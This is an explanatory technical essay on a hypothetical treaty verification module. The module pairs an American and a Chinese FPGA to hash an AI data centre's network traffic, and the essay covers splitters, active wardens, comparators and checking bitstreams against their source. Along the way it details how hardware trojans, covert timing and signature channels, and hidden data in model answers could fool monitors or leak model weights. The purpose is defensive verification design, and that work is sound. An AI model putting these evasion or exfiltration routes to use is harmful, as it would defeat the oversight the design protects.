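# Pairing American and Chinese FPGAs in one treaty verification module

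## Why put chips from two rival countries in one module

If the United States and China agreed to limit what their AI data centres may run, each would want evidence from inside the other's buildings. Collecting it would require instruments, much as nuclear arms control requires seals and radiation detectors. One candidate is a treaty verification module that contains two reprogrammable chips, one from an American vendor and one from a Chinese vendor. Both chips run the same logic on the same input, and the module accepts a result only when the two outputs match. The agreement is hypothetical and nobody has built the module, but researchers have begun to publish similar designs.

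In this example, the module sits on a fibre-optic link that connects the internal network of an AI data centre in the United States to the outside world. The link carries 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) per second, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives as a typical figure for a data centre's edge. Customers' questions to a language model come in over the link, and the model's answers go out, along with file transfers and engineers' login sessions. The host is the American company that owns the building, together with its government. The monitor is the Chinese inspectorate that reads the module's reports. AI papers often call the host and monitor the "prover" and "verifier". A reciprocal treaty would put an identical module in a Chinese data centre and swap the roles.

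The traffic contains customers' data and trade secrets, so the module sends the monitor only hashes, and the host keeps the traffic. A hash is a short string of digits that a fixed mathematical procedure computes from data of any length. Nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash or find other data with the same hash. Months later, the monitor can pick some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. Computers in a guarded facility then check that data without showing it to the monitor's staff. The host cannot substitute cleaner data, because it would not match the hash. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random picks catch at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 picks expose a falsification rate of one in a thousand with 96% confidence, however much traffic the link carried.

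*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes network taps of this kind among its layers of verification, because the logs can show that a data centre's real communications do not fit the work it declared. Taps do not help with data centres that the monitor does not know about.

### Two demands on one device

The scheme depends on the hashes matching the actual traffic. A host that controlled the hashing chip could make it emit hashes of harmless, invented traffic while sending something else. A monitor that controlled the chip could use it to steal the host's AI model by sending out encrypted pieces of the model in place of hashes. Both look like random digits, so no one reading the output would notice anything odd.

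This problem arose decades ago in nuclear arms control, where its two halves are called certification and authentication. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (Brotz 2019), a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, describes certification as the host satisfying itself that the device can safely run inside its buildings and will leak no secrets beyond what the treaty discloses. In authentication, the inspectors satisfy themselves that the data are correct and complete. Both require checking that the device does everything the parties agreed on and nothing else.

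The second check is the hard one, and the two processes also interfere with each other. Whoever last had sole control of the device had the chance to tamper with it. Buying a commercial product does not help, since Brotz counts equipment as host-provided if the host was the last to have sole control of it. An inspector might want to take the device away afterwards and examine it, but the host will not want that if its secrets have passed through the device.

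### What can hide in a chip

The chips in the module are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). An FPGA is manufactured as a large grid of small logic elements with switchable wiring between them, and an engineer sets its circuit afterwards by loading a file. The same chip can process radar signals in one product and hash network packets in another. The engineer starts from a hardware description, which is text that looks like a program but specifies a circuit. Software called the toolchain converts this description into a netlist, a list of logic elements and the connections between them. It then fits the netlist onto the chip and writes the bitstream, the vendor-specific file that configures the FPGA. FPGAs suit a network monitor because a small fixed circuit can hash traffic as fast as it arrives, with no operating system for an attacker to break into.

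A hardware trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip that alters its behaviour or leaks data. It typically has a trigger, which keeps it dormant until some condition holds, and a payload, which does the damage. The condition can be a particular sequence of data or something physical such as a temperature or a voltage, as Waltoft-Olsen, Øverlier and Dyrkolbotn (2025) explain in their review *Trojan-Free FPGA Hardware?*

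In the example module, the host could supply the trigger at any time, since its traffic runs through the chip. Suppose the trojan activates when a packet contains one particular 128-bit value, and from then on the chip produces hashes of a harmless recording. Testers who feed the chip random packets would have to hit one value among roughly 3 × 10^38. At a hundred million packets a second, they would send only about 3 × 10^15 in a year, so the chip would almost certainly pass the test.

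A chip can be tampered with at many points. Its designer buys circuit blocks from other firms, uses another company's design software and usually sends the finished design to another company's factory. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from NIST, the American standards agency, notes that most chip design companies now rely on offshore foundries. Even governments do, because leading-edge factories cost so much, according to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (Trippel, Shin and colleagues, 2019).

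### Why inspection does not settle it

The two sides could instead examine one chip together and agree that it is clean. This is at least imaginable for the bitstream. Brotz distinguishes an exact comparison, in which inspectors match a file bit for bit against a trusted copy, from a functional comparison, in which they work out what a design does and check that against a list of agreed functions. Once both sides trust one bitstream, an exact comparison can show with little doubt that the module has loaded it. Getting to that trusted copy takes a series of functional comparisons: the hardware description against the requirements, the netlist against the hardware description, and the bitstream against the netlist. Each leaves some room for error, and for many such steps the tools are still a research topic or do not exist.

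The silicon is harder to check than the file. Inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer and photograph it under a microscope, but this destroys the chip and leaves them uncertain about the one in the module. It is also too slow and costly to do at scale. Gentler methods look for anomalies in a chip's heat or electromagnetic emissions, but they generally need a reference chip known to be clean, which nobody has. Waltoft-Olsen and colleagues describe a laser technique that can reveal dormant circuitry without a reference, but the inspector has to take the chip off its board, often open its package, and use a specialised laser microscope. They conclude that all these methods are infeasible for the people who buy and use FPGAs. A treaty inspectorate has far more money than an electricity company, so that conclusion does not carry over directly.

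*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in April by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, models the threats from design through manufacturing, evaluates the known countermeasures, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It recommends layered defences, strictest for the most critical chips, with neutral verification bodies to get around the industry's secrecy. The attacks include doctored circuit blocks from outside suppliers, silicon swapped inside the package, and trojans made by altering the dopants, the trace impurities that determine how a transistor conducts. A dopant trojan adds no gates and leaves the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope may not show it, and no one can patch it out once the chip is in service.

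Since the early 1990s, laboratories have worked on "information barriers" for arms control, devices that measure the radiation from a warhead and show the inspector only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that almost thirty years of development had not produced one widely accepted system, and attributes this to a lack of trust in the electronics. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016), a joint presentation by Sandia and its British counterpart AWE, describes processors as probably the most complex components in such equipment and so the hardest to verify.

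One response is to make the electronics very simple. Kütt and Glaser built their barrier around the 6502, the processor of the Apple IIe, which has about 4,200 transistors and dates from the 1970s. Nobody at that time could plausibly have planted a backdoor aimed at an instrument that had not yet been designed. The prototype told similar radiation sources apart in two to three minutes, but it needs about 50 microseconds to record a single radiation event, during which a full 100 Gb/s link delivers 625,000 bytes. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes a warhead check whose secrecy does not depend on electronics or software at all. That approach is possible when measuring a physical object, but network traffic is already digital, and hashing it at line speed takes a modern chip.

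### Trusting one chip each

Using two FPGAs avoids the inspection problem because each side needs to trust only the chip it can vouch for. A false report passes only if both chips produce it.

In the American data centre, a host that wants to hide a forbidden workload may well be able to corrupt the American chip with its government's help. The Chinese chip would still compute the correct hash, so the two outputs would differ and the module would accept neither. A monitor that wants to smuggle out secrets disguised as hashes may be able to corrupt the Chinese chip, but the American chip's correct hash would expose the difference. To cheat successfully, either side would also need to corrupt the chip from the other side's supply chain. The same argument applies to the module in China, with the roles reversed.

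*A Touch of Evil* (Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues, 2017) provides a precedent for this reasoning. It describes a device for handling cryptographic keys, built from 120 commercial security chips that its designers did not trust. They divided each key among several chips so that no single chip ever held it. The design stays secure as long as one chip in the group is good, even if nobody can tell which. If each of *k* chips has an independent chance *p* of being bad, the chance that the group is secure is 1 − *p*^*k*, so two chips with a one-in-ten chance each give 99%.

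That formula is a poor basis for a treaty. A cautious monitor should assume that the host's government has corrupted the American chip, which puts *p*, the probability of compromise, near 1 for that chip, and a cautious host should assume the same of the Chinese one. The stronger argument comes from Mavroudis and colleagues, who point out that their system stays secure even if every chip is compromised, provided that the culprits do not all collude. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on the same false hash, which is unlikely because of the same rivalry that makes a jointly trusted chip so hard to get. The rivalry is also a reason to prefer this pair to a single chip from a neutral country, since each side might suspect the other of having already corrupted the neutral supplier.

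Engineers have long cross-checked dissimilar computers in aircraft, though mostly to guard against accidental faults. Cankaya proposes something similar for AI treaties in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper assumes that the host and the monitor are each a government colluding with all its companies. Under that assumption, Cankaya lists as "always untrusted, even if inspected" any processing device that the relying party did not have fabricated and assembled at home. Cankaya says network taps should ideally consist of several minimal devices from different supply chains that compute the same hashes and check each other.

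The same paper makes the fullest case against mutually trusted chips. Proving that something is absent is hard in principle, and the dopant trojan shows how well an attacker can hide a change to a chip. On the nuclear record, Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". A perfect processor would still depend on the signal-processing chip that turns light from the fibre into bits, and securing even that chip for one country's own use takes years and expensive infrastructure. A treaty might need instruments within weeks or months, so they should come from parts already on the market. The paper advises the field to "strongly de-prioritize" general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust.

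Others still pursue that goal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a guarantee processor on the AI chip itself that could make verifiable statements about what the chip has done and will do. The institute's own earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), is less pessimistic than Cankaya. It says that building a fast processor both sides trust "may be a difficult task" with little precedent, so work should start early, and that a separate processor used only for governance needs much less performance than the AI chip. This view has some merit, since Cankaya concedes that arms-control researchers have managed to make extremely minimal custom chips, and a hashing circuit is relatively small. But a jointly trusted hashing chip for a 100 Gb/s link would still have to be made in somebody's factory. The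 pair of FPGAs looks like the better option for a treaty that arrives soon, and work to improve trust in each chip can continue separately.

Searches of English-language preprints found no proposal to pair an American FPGA with a Chinese one, though Chinese engineering journals may contain one. The closest published design is the Secure Gateway Device of Cankaya and colleagues, a network tap in which no processor has to be trusted by both sides. It exists only on paper. The American-Chinese pairing is an inference from Cankaya's call for separate supply chains, but choosing one vendor from each country does not guarantee that separation, because a vendor's nationality does not determine where its chips are made. The main American FPGA vendors are AMD (which bought Xilinx), Altera, Lattice and Microchip, and the main Chinese ones are Gowin, Anlogic, Pango Microsystems and Fudan Microelectronics.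 A bitstream for one vendor's chip will not configure another's, so the same circuit has to be built separately for each chip.

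## Running the same logic on two different FPGAs

A packet carrying part of a model's answer to a customer reaches the module as pulses of light in a glass fibre. A passive optical splitter passes most of the light onward and diverts a little to each of the two FPGAs, one American and one Chinese. Each FPGA has its own transceiver, which turns the light into bits. The circuit on the chip finds where the packet begins and ends, strips off the headers that routers use to deliver it, and hashes the remaining payload together with those of neighbouring packets to produce a 256-bit hash. The two chips do this independently, and a comparator checks that their hashes are identical before the module sends one to the monitor.

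The circuit hashes only payloads because the host must be able to reproduce the hashed data months later, and data centres seldom keep packet headers for long. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that losing a single random number from a header makes the whole hash impossible to reproduce.

Hashing more packets together also helps protect secrecy, because the monitor could try to recover a short message by hashing guesses until one matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip making 200 trillion guesses a second could recover any ordinary text shorter than about seven tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time prevents this, even if each packet carries only one token.

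### Copying the light before any electronics

If the American chip received the light and passed the bits on to the Chinese chip, the module would need one fewer transceiver, but a corrupted American chip could replace the real traffic with a harmless recording. The Chinese chip would hash the recording correctly, the two hashes would match, and the monitor would accept evidence of traffic that never existed. Putting the Chinese chip first would expose the host instead. A corrupted Chinese chip could feed altered data to both circuits, and the host would appear to be cheating when it later couldn't produce the records behind the hashes.

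Both chips therefore need the same light before any electronics have handled it. A splitter can provide this because it has no transistors or firmware. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes two common types, one made of two glass strands fused together so that light leaks from one core into the other, and one made of a small glass chip with light channels etched into it. Inspectors from both sides can examine transparent glass far more easily than a processor. An optical isolator, which passes light in only one direction, can stop an FPGA from sending signals back into the live fibre.

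Both FPGAs must receive enough light from the same fibre. In the 400 Gb/s transceivers that Cankaya analyses, each laser sends roughly 1 to 2 milliwatts down the fibre. A splitter that diverts a tenth of it yields 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts, or 0.05 to 0.1 for each FPGA. A sensitive laboratory receiver that Cankaya cites needs about 0.11 milliwatts, and receivers with more sensitive detectors, already on sale, need about 0.06. The pair would probably need the more sensitive kind or a stronger initial signal.

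The splitter also leaves a gap, because each receiver decodes only the signal it was built for, and a host could hide messages in the copied light by using another wavelength or the polarisation. The usual remedy is to receive the traffic, turn it into bits, and retransmit it with a new laser, so that only the bits get through. Splitters placed just after that laser would give both FPGAs a clean copy at full strength.

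### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues' Secure Gateway Device, published in April 2026, combines splitters with retransmission. It would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts internet traffic, so it would handle readable data. If some traffic stayed encrypted, the device would hash the encrypted version and the host would store the keys for later checks.

An outgoing packet first passes through an "active warden", a device that rewrites every header field the sender can freely choose, because those choices can carry messages. For example, a client that picks port 5000 or 5001 for each connection can send one bit per connection, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The warden can set some fields to zero, but others must stay unpredictable, because outsiders could hijack a connection if they could guess its starting sequence number. The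 warden therefore needs random numbers, and whoever supplies them could use them to send messages.

The design solves this with a coin-flip protocol. The host's device and the monitor's device each choose a number and publish a commitment to it, such as its hash. Once both commitments are published, the devices reveal their numbers, and the warden uses a combination of the two. Neither party can steer the result, because each commits before learning the other's number. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk, so no packet has to wait for one. Both parties watch the warden's output through splitters and check that it uses the numbers in the right order.

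The gaps between packets can also carry messages, so the warden stores packets for about 10 milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule at full speed. At 100 Gb/s that window holds up to 625,000 small packets, and varying their number alone could convey about 19 bits per window. The order of packets from different connections could convey far more. To prevent both, the warden fixes the number of packets per connection in each window and sends the connections in a set order.

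A hash processor then computes the hashes and sends them to the monitor over a separate fibre. A splitter on that fibre gives the host a copy, so the host can recompute every hash from its own records and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The host also controls a device that re-times the hashes, which prevents the processor from signalling to the monitor through delays or flickers of light. The monitor's equipment checks that device through another splitter. Both parties can add timestamps when the hashes arrive.

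So far Cankaya and colleagues have run the design only as a Python simulation, at about 39 Mb/s, or roughly one 2,600th of the speed of the example link. Python is slow, so the simulation's speed is a poor measure of the design's, and other researchers have built wardens for 100 Gb/s links out of network switches. The whole combination remains untested under attack. A large leak also remains, because a host could hide data in the wording of its model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 AI chips could leak about 40 Mb/s this way in the worst case, enough to export a one-terabyte model in under three days.

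The gateway device has a single hash processor, and the host checks its work from a copy. A leak disguised as a hash therefore reaches the monitor at the same moment as the copy reaches the host. In the pair of FPGAs, the American chip would do the host's check inside the module, before the monitor receives anything. Checking earlier requires two very different chips to produce exactly the same output every time, with no pause for anyone to resolve discrepancies.

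### From one description to two bitstreams

Engineers would write the hashing circuit once, as a hardware description, and run it through two toolchains. Synthesis produces a netlist by mapping the circuit onto lookup tables. A lookup table is a small memory that stores the output for every combination of its inputs, so a table with six inputs holds 64 bits. Lattice's iCE40 chips have four-input tables, while AMD's Xilinx 7-series has six-input tables that can each serve as two smaller ones. Synthesis therefore divides the same hash circuit differently for each chip.

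The toolchain then chooses a physical location on the chip for every piece and a route for every wire. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson note in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines* that this step runs after engineers have finished most of their checks and that its output is too complicated to inspect by hand. They knew of no earlier research that directly examined whether such tools work correctly.

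Ordinary logic carries over from one vendor to another fairly well. The specialised blocks that vendors build into their chips do not.

| Part of the chip | What differs between vendors | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory blocks | Size, delay before a read returns data, result of reading and writing one address at the same moment | Put the block behind a wrapper and never read an address while writing to it |
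| Arithmetic blocks | Width of the multipliers, number of internal stages | Leave them out, since the SHA-3 hash function needs only bitwise logic and rotations |
| Clock circuits | Available frequencies, time needed to stabilise | Let a wrapper supply one clock and a "ready" signal |
| Transceivers | Amount of data delivered per cycle, delay, treatment of damaged packets | Let a wrapper deliver whole packets with their start, end and any error marked |
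| Start-up values | Contents of registers and memories after power-up | Reset every register and write to each memory address before reading it |

A wrapper is a thin layer of vendor-specific code that makes a block behave in an agreed way. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that this works at scale. *Harmonia* describes a system that Douyin, the Chinese video platform, runs on tens of thousands of FPGAs. They compared common blocks such as memory controllers and Ethernet interfaces on Xilinx and Intel chips, and found tens to hundreds of differences in connections and settings. In five typical applications, the code that linked the chip to networks, memory and computers made up 66% to 87% of the handwritten hardware code. Wrappers and reusable blocks cut the work of writing that code by 69% to 93%, and the added circuitry took less than 0.63% of the chip's resources.

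Both vendors in that comparison were American, so a Chinese FPGA could be harder to accommodate. The principle still applies, though. In a treaty module, each wrapper runs on only one of the two chips, so a wrapper mistake that changed the hash would cause a mismatch between the chips. A mistake in the shared core would affect both chips alike, so inspectors have a reason to concentrate on the core.

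### Why honest chips can disagree

Two untampered chips with correct bitstreams can still produce different hashes.

Each chip is clocked by its own quartz oscillator, and Ethernet allows an oscillator to be off by 100 parts per million. Two circuits that nominally run at 300 MHz could therefore drift apart by up to 60,000 cycles every second. The drift doesn't change the hash if the hash depends only on the bytes and their order, not on the cycle in which they arrive. Small buffers between the transceiver and the hash circuit absorb the difference.

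The two chips' clocks would disagree in the last digits, so hashes that included timestamps would not match. The chips should leave time out of the hash and let the parties record when each hash arrives, as in the gateway device, where Cankaya sees no need for microsecond precision. Cankaya and colleagues list a time window as one way to decide which packets go into each hash, but at 100 Gb/s the smallest packets can follow one another every 7 nanoseconds, so the two clocks would often put a packet in different windows. The chips should instead end each group after a fixed number of packets.

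Packets on one fibre reach both chips in the same order, but traffic into and out of the building usually travels on separate fibres, and the two chips may finish reading packets from them in a different sequence. Each fibre should therefore have its own numbered series of hashes. Cankaya and colleagues report about 34 Gb/s for a single SHA-3 circuit on an older Xilinx chip, so the example link needs three or four circuits in parallel, and these may also finish in a different order on each chip. The order stays the same if every chip hands out groups of packets to its circuits in a fixed rotation and collects the hashes in the same rotation.

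Lost packets are harder to deal with. Each chip reads its own faint copy of the light, so noise can damage a packet in one chip and leave it intact in the other. A single wrong bit changes the hash. The 100 Gb/s Ethernet standard aims for no more than one wrong bit in 10^12, which would still allow one every ten seconds on a full link. Real links usually do much better, and error-correcting codes repair most of the damage. Every packet also carries a checksum, so a chip can flag a damaged packet and the group it belongs to. The design must keep a chip from losing a packet without noticing, because that would shift the boundaries of every later group. The device that retransmits the traffic could insert a numbered marker after every hundred packets, and the chips would start a new group at each marker. A lost packet would then spoil only one hash.

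If each FPGA generated its own random numbers, for instance to mix into a hash so that nobody could guess the message behind it, their outputs would not match. Both chips should therefore receive the same random numbers from the coin-flip protocol.

### Comparing messages instead of clock cycles

Some safety-critical computers contain two identical processors that share a clock, and a circuit compares their outputs every cycle. This arrangement, called lockstep, catches a fault almost at once, but it requires the two processors to take exactly the same number of cycles for every step.

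FPGAs from two vendors cannot run in lockstep, matching each other cycle by cycle. Their transceivers have different delays, their memory blocks return data after different numbers of cycles, and their toolchains break the circuit into pieces that run at different top speeds. An engineer could feed both chips from one clock and add delays to the faster one, but each new version of either toolchain could undo that work. Both chips still produce the same finished hash, so the module has to compare their outputs message by message. It numbers the hashes, holds the one that arrives first, and compares it with the matching hash from the other chip when that arrives.

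The comparator needs little memory to wait for the slower chip. A hundred full-size packets of 1,500 bytes take 12 microseconds to pass at 100 Gb/s, so each chip emits about 83,000 hashes, or 2.7 megabytes, a second. If one chip lagged by 100 microseconds, the comparator would have to hold about nine hashes, less than 300 bytes.

Message-by-message comparison does not check when each hash arrives, so a corrupted chip could encode information by delaying some hashes. The module should therefore release matched hashes on a fixed schedule, much as the gateway device re-times its own.

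### Checking a bitstream against the source

Both governments can read the hardware description, but researchers have shown that an attacker can exploit the normal behaviour of FPGA design tools to insert a trojan's trigger during compilation, leaving no trace in the source. Each party therefore wants assurance that the bitstream in the chip it relies on implements the agreed source, and ideally that the other chip's bitstream does too.

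The standard method is formal equivalence checking, in which software tries to prove that two circuits behave identically for every possible input. *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs* (2025) explains that the method can struggle when synthesis heavily restructures a circuit. Comparing bitstreams is harder. According to the survey *SoK* (2026), vendors typically do not disclose which bit controls which component on the chip, so someone has to work that out before software can convert a bitstream back into a netlist. The recovered netlist also lacks the internal signal names that a checker would normally use to match up the two circuits.

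In *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance* (2021), Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders of Brigham Young University tested whether a commercial checker could match FPGA bitstreams to their source designs. In an early test, the design tools removed one redundant register from a 32-bit counter that blinked a light, and the checker reported a mismatch even though the change was harmless. The team then compiled a set of benchmark circuits for Lattice's iCE40 chips, converted the bitstreams back into netlists, and compared them with the source. With the standard tools, the checker confirmed only 12% of the bitstreams, and the other 88% were false alarms.

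Three changes raised the figure to 100%. The team ran the source through Yosys, an open-source synthesis program, before handing the design to Lattice's software. They compared the bitstream with the netlist from Yosys instead of the original text, and they used a checker made for FPGAs. They also tampered with the designs, making 20 modifications per benchmark by changing lookup tables, crossing wires and tapping internal signals. The method caught every modification that changed a circuit's function.

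The adapted process used 15% to 17% more lookup tables. Checking an untouched design took between 3 seconds and 5 minutes, but checking a tampered one could take hours, and a few checks had not finished after a week. The largest circuit had about 4,000 lookup tables. Someone must also trust Yosys or inspect it, because the comparison begins with its output. *Yosys+nextpnr* (2019), which describes pairing Yosys with an open-source placement tool, predicted that engineers would keep using certified vendor tools for mission-critical designs.

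*Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison* (McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders, 2023) describes a faster method for the Xilinx 7-series. Vendor software makes small changes when it fits a netlist onto the chip, such as swapping the inputs of a lookup table or merging two tables into one. The program makes the same changes to the original netlist, which should then match the bitstream component by component. It starts from the external pins, whose positions are known, and pairs up components wherever only one candidate fits. If the vendor's software misreports its changes, the pairing fails, so false information can make the program reject a correct bitstream but can't make it accept an incorrect one.

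The program verified 42 designs and caught all 100 random errors that the team injected into each one. The largest design had 13,164 lookup tables and took just under four minutes. Another 13 designs failed because of gaps in the outside tools that read the netlists and bitstreams. Based on Cankaya and colleagues' figures, the example module's four SHA-3 circuits would need about 22,000 lookup tables. Checking them would take around eleven minutes even if the running time grew with the square of the size.

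The method still has gaps that matter here. It compares the bitstream with a netlist, so the step from source to netlist needs a separate check. The tools that read the bitstream support lookup tables, registers, clock generators and some memory blocks, but not the 100 Gb/s transceivers. The program also ignores circuits that aren't connected to any of the chip's inputs or outputs, so other software would have to look for them.

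Siemens says that two tools together cover the whole route from source to bitstream. Its own checker compares the source with the final netlist, and a tool from Graf Research compares that netlist with the bitstream. The Siemens checker depends on direct integration with FPGA vendors' software. Another option is to generate the bitstream with an independent program and compare it with the vendor's. *An Open Implementation Flow for the Xilinx Spartan-3E and Spartan-6* (2026) reports byte-for-byte matches on all the designs checked. That test covers only the final step, from finished layout to bitstream, and both chip families are too old for a 100 Gb/s link.

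None of these studies tested a Chinese FPGA. The American side would therefore have little published work to help it check the Chinese bitstream, while the Chinese side could draw on years of public work on Xilinx and Lattice chips. A treaty could narrow the gap by requiring both vendors to give the inspectors the full bitstream format for the chosen chips. The parties could also agree to switch off the toolchain's more aggressive optimisations, which would make the circuit somewhat larger but easier to check.

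## Comparing the outputs and handling a mismatch

Hashing shrinks the traffic so much that comparing the results takes little hardware. Suppose each hash covers 64 KiB of traffic, or about 44 full-size packets. At 100 Gb/s in one direction, each chip then produces about 191,000 SHA3-256 hashes a second. At 256 bits per hash, the comparator has to check 49 Mb/s from each chip, about one two-thousandth of the traffic rate. A circuit that compares 32 bits at a time would make about 1.5 million comparisons a second, which logic chips from the 1970s could do.

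The comparator's load depends on how much traffic goes into each hash. One hash for every 200-byte packet would give it 16 Gb/s to check. Cankaya and colleagues point out that a single hash for a month of traffic would need almost no storage, but checking it would mean recomputing the whole month. They list the best amount of traffic per hash as an open question that the host and the monitor would have to settle in advance.

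### Where to put the comparator

The strictest design puts the comparator inside the module as a gate that releases a hash only if both chips produced it. The host relies on the American chip to expose a leak, and the monitor relies on the Chinese chip to expose a false report. Both parties also have to trust the gate, because if it passed hashes from one chip alone, the other chip would be useless.

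Because the comparator is simple, the parties could build it from large, old-fashioned logic gates that both can inspect, much as Kütt and Glaser did with their vintage processor. Alternatively, each party could supply its own comparator, and the hashes could pass through both in turn, so that either party can block a mismatch. The last device in the chain could still substitute its own hash. A splitter on the outgoing fibre would expose this by returning a copy to the other party's equipment, as in the Secure Gateway Device.

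The gate also needs one-way links from the chips, so that neither chip receives the other's hashes. A trojan that copies the other chip's output is much easier to build than one that computes the same false hash by itself.

A module could send both series of hashes to both parties instead of using a shared comparator. Each party would compare them on its own computers, so the monitor would have to trust only the Chinese chip and its own equipment, and the host only the American chip and its own equipment. This design is riskier for the host, because the Chinese chip's output would reach the monitor before anyone had checked it. If that chip sent pieces of the AI model in place of hashes, the host would notice immediately but could not get back what had already been sent. At 49 Mb/s, a one-terabyte model would take about 45 hours to send. A host that cut the fibre within a second would leak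 only about 6 MB, but that is more than enough for an encryption key, which fits inside a single hash.

The third option, used in the Secure Gateway Device, is for the monitor to trust the single hashing chip and the host to recompute its hashes. The host has to trust its own computers, its re-timing device and the splitter that shows it everything that leaves. As with two separate streams, the host would spot a leak only afterwards. Disputes would also be hard to settle, because neither side has reason to believe the other's evidence, whether that is the host's records or the monitor's chip. In the pair of FPGAs, both chips read the same light at the same moment, so detecting a mismatch does not depend on anyone's records.

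For the example module the gate looks best, since the host's most valuable secrets include some very short ones. It also simplifies the alarm. Cankaya asks what alarm channel could withstand a hostile state when two mutually distrusted processors disagree. A gate that releases hashes on a fixed schedule needs no separate alarm channel, because a missing hash is itself the alarm. The host could cut the fibre, but it could not hide the resulting gap.

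### Sandia's comparator

McGovney and Jensen describe a gate of this kind in *Secure Embedded System Design Methodologies for Military Cryptographic Systems* (2016). They designed it at Sandia for equipment that must never switch on a protected component without a valid password, even if part of the equipment fails. Two processors, alpha and beta, run the same job and write their results to separate registers. A comparator passes the data on only if every bit matches.

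When the power comes on, the comparator tests itself while both processors wait. A test circuit feeds signals into every comparing gate and monitors the output of every blocking gate. It condenses the test signals and the responses into a checksum, which the comparator does not store. Once the processors start, their software also checks that value, so a broken test circuit cannot pass the self-test on its own.

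In normal operation, each output bit from alpha and the matching bit from beta go to two comparing gates side by side. Each gate outputs a 1 if the two bits are equal. Either gate can report a difference, so a single broken one cannot hide a mismatch. The bit then passes only if two blocking gates in a row are both open. If one sticks open, the other still stops the bit.

A mismatch sets off a latched alarm, which stays on even if the two outputs later agree. The alarm clears the output registers. Neither processor can switch it off; only a reset of the whole system can, and the reset repeats the self-test. Without the latch, two malfunctioning processors could keep writing values until a pair happened to match.

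McGovney and Jensen also make sure that a malfunction produces a mismatch. Each processor stores the correct output scrambled with a different value, which it can compute only from the password. If a fault makes the processors write their outputs without the password, they write two unrelated patterns, and each bit has an even chance of matching. Sixteen random bits all match about once in 65,000 tries (1.5 × 10^−5), and 32 bits about once in 4.3 billion (2.3 × 10^−10). By the same arithmetic, a full 256-bit hash would match about once in 10^77 tries.

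These odds apply only to accidents. The number of bits hardly matters against a deliberate attacker, because false hashes from a single corrupted chip will not match the honest chip's at any practical width, and if one party has corrupted both chips, their false hashes will match every time.

The comparator has to check every bit that leaves the module, even though a wrong hash would match the correct one on a given 32 bits only once in 4.3 billion times by chance. If the comparator checked only those 32 bits, a corrupted chip whose output went to the monitor could compute the correct hash, keep the 32 bits, and fill the other 224 with stolen data. It would pass every comparison and leak 43 Mb/s. The self-test can't rule out tampering either, since it finds broken gates but not a trojan in the comparator that waits for a trigger.

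The latched alarm also needs changing for a treaty. Sandia's equipment can safely stop producing output after a mismatch. If a treaty module did the same, traffic would flow unrecorded, and a host could use the American chip to force a mismatch whenever it wanted to avoid recording. If a mismatch stopped the traffic instead, a corrupted Chinese chip could cut an American data centre off from the internet. One option is to put two complete modules on each link and stop the traffic only when neither can produce matching hashes. Either module could then lock after a persistent mismatch while the other keeps working.

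### Comparing before signing

The monitor needs to know that a hash came from the module and not from another device in the host's building. The usual proof is a digital signature, which a chip computes from a message and its own secret key, and which anyone can check with the matching public key. The two chips hold different keys, so their signatures on the same hash will differ. If they shared a key, either chip could sign a false report alone, and their signatures might still differ because several common methods use a new random number for each signature.

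The module should therefore compare the hashes before signing them. Each chip then signs the matched hash, and the monitor accepts only hashes that carry both signatures. Before anything leaves the module, each chip can check the other's signature with that chip's public key.

Signing gives a corrupted chip a new way to leak stolen data, because it could encode the data in its choice of the signature's random number and the other chip would still find the signature valid. The parties could prevent this with a method that allows only one valid signature for each message and key, such as RSA with fixed padding. They could also limit the leak by signing less often, for instance once a second, with one signature covering a summary of that second's 191,000 hashes. Cankaya raises the idea of signing running summaries for another reason, to keep the host from dropping hashes unnoticed on their way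 to the monitor.

### What a mismatch proves

If the two hashes differ, at least one of them is wrong. The mismatch does not show which hash is wrong or whether someone caused the error deliberately. The cause could be a trojan in either chip, a mistake in a wrapper or toolchain, noise in one chip's copy of the light, a loose connector, or a fault in the comparator.

Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and describes two ways it could undermine an agreement. If a cheater knows that others will accept "malfunction" as an excuse, the module deters less. If the monitor treats every technical fault as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement. As a warning, Cankaya cites the confident but mistaken intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn what false alarms look like, and agreeing on a series of investigations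 that reliably ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

When the two chips' outputs differ, the host's stored traffic alone cannot show which chip is faulty. If the American chip hashed a harmless recording while the real traffic went out, the host would store the same recording. That recording would match the American chip's hash and make the honest Chinese chip look faulty.

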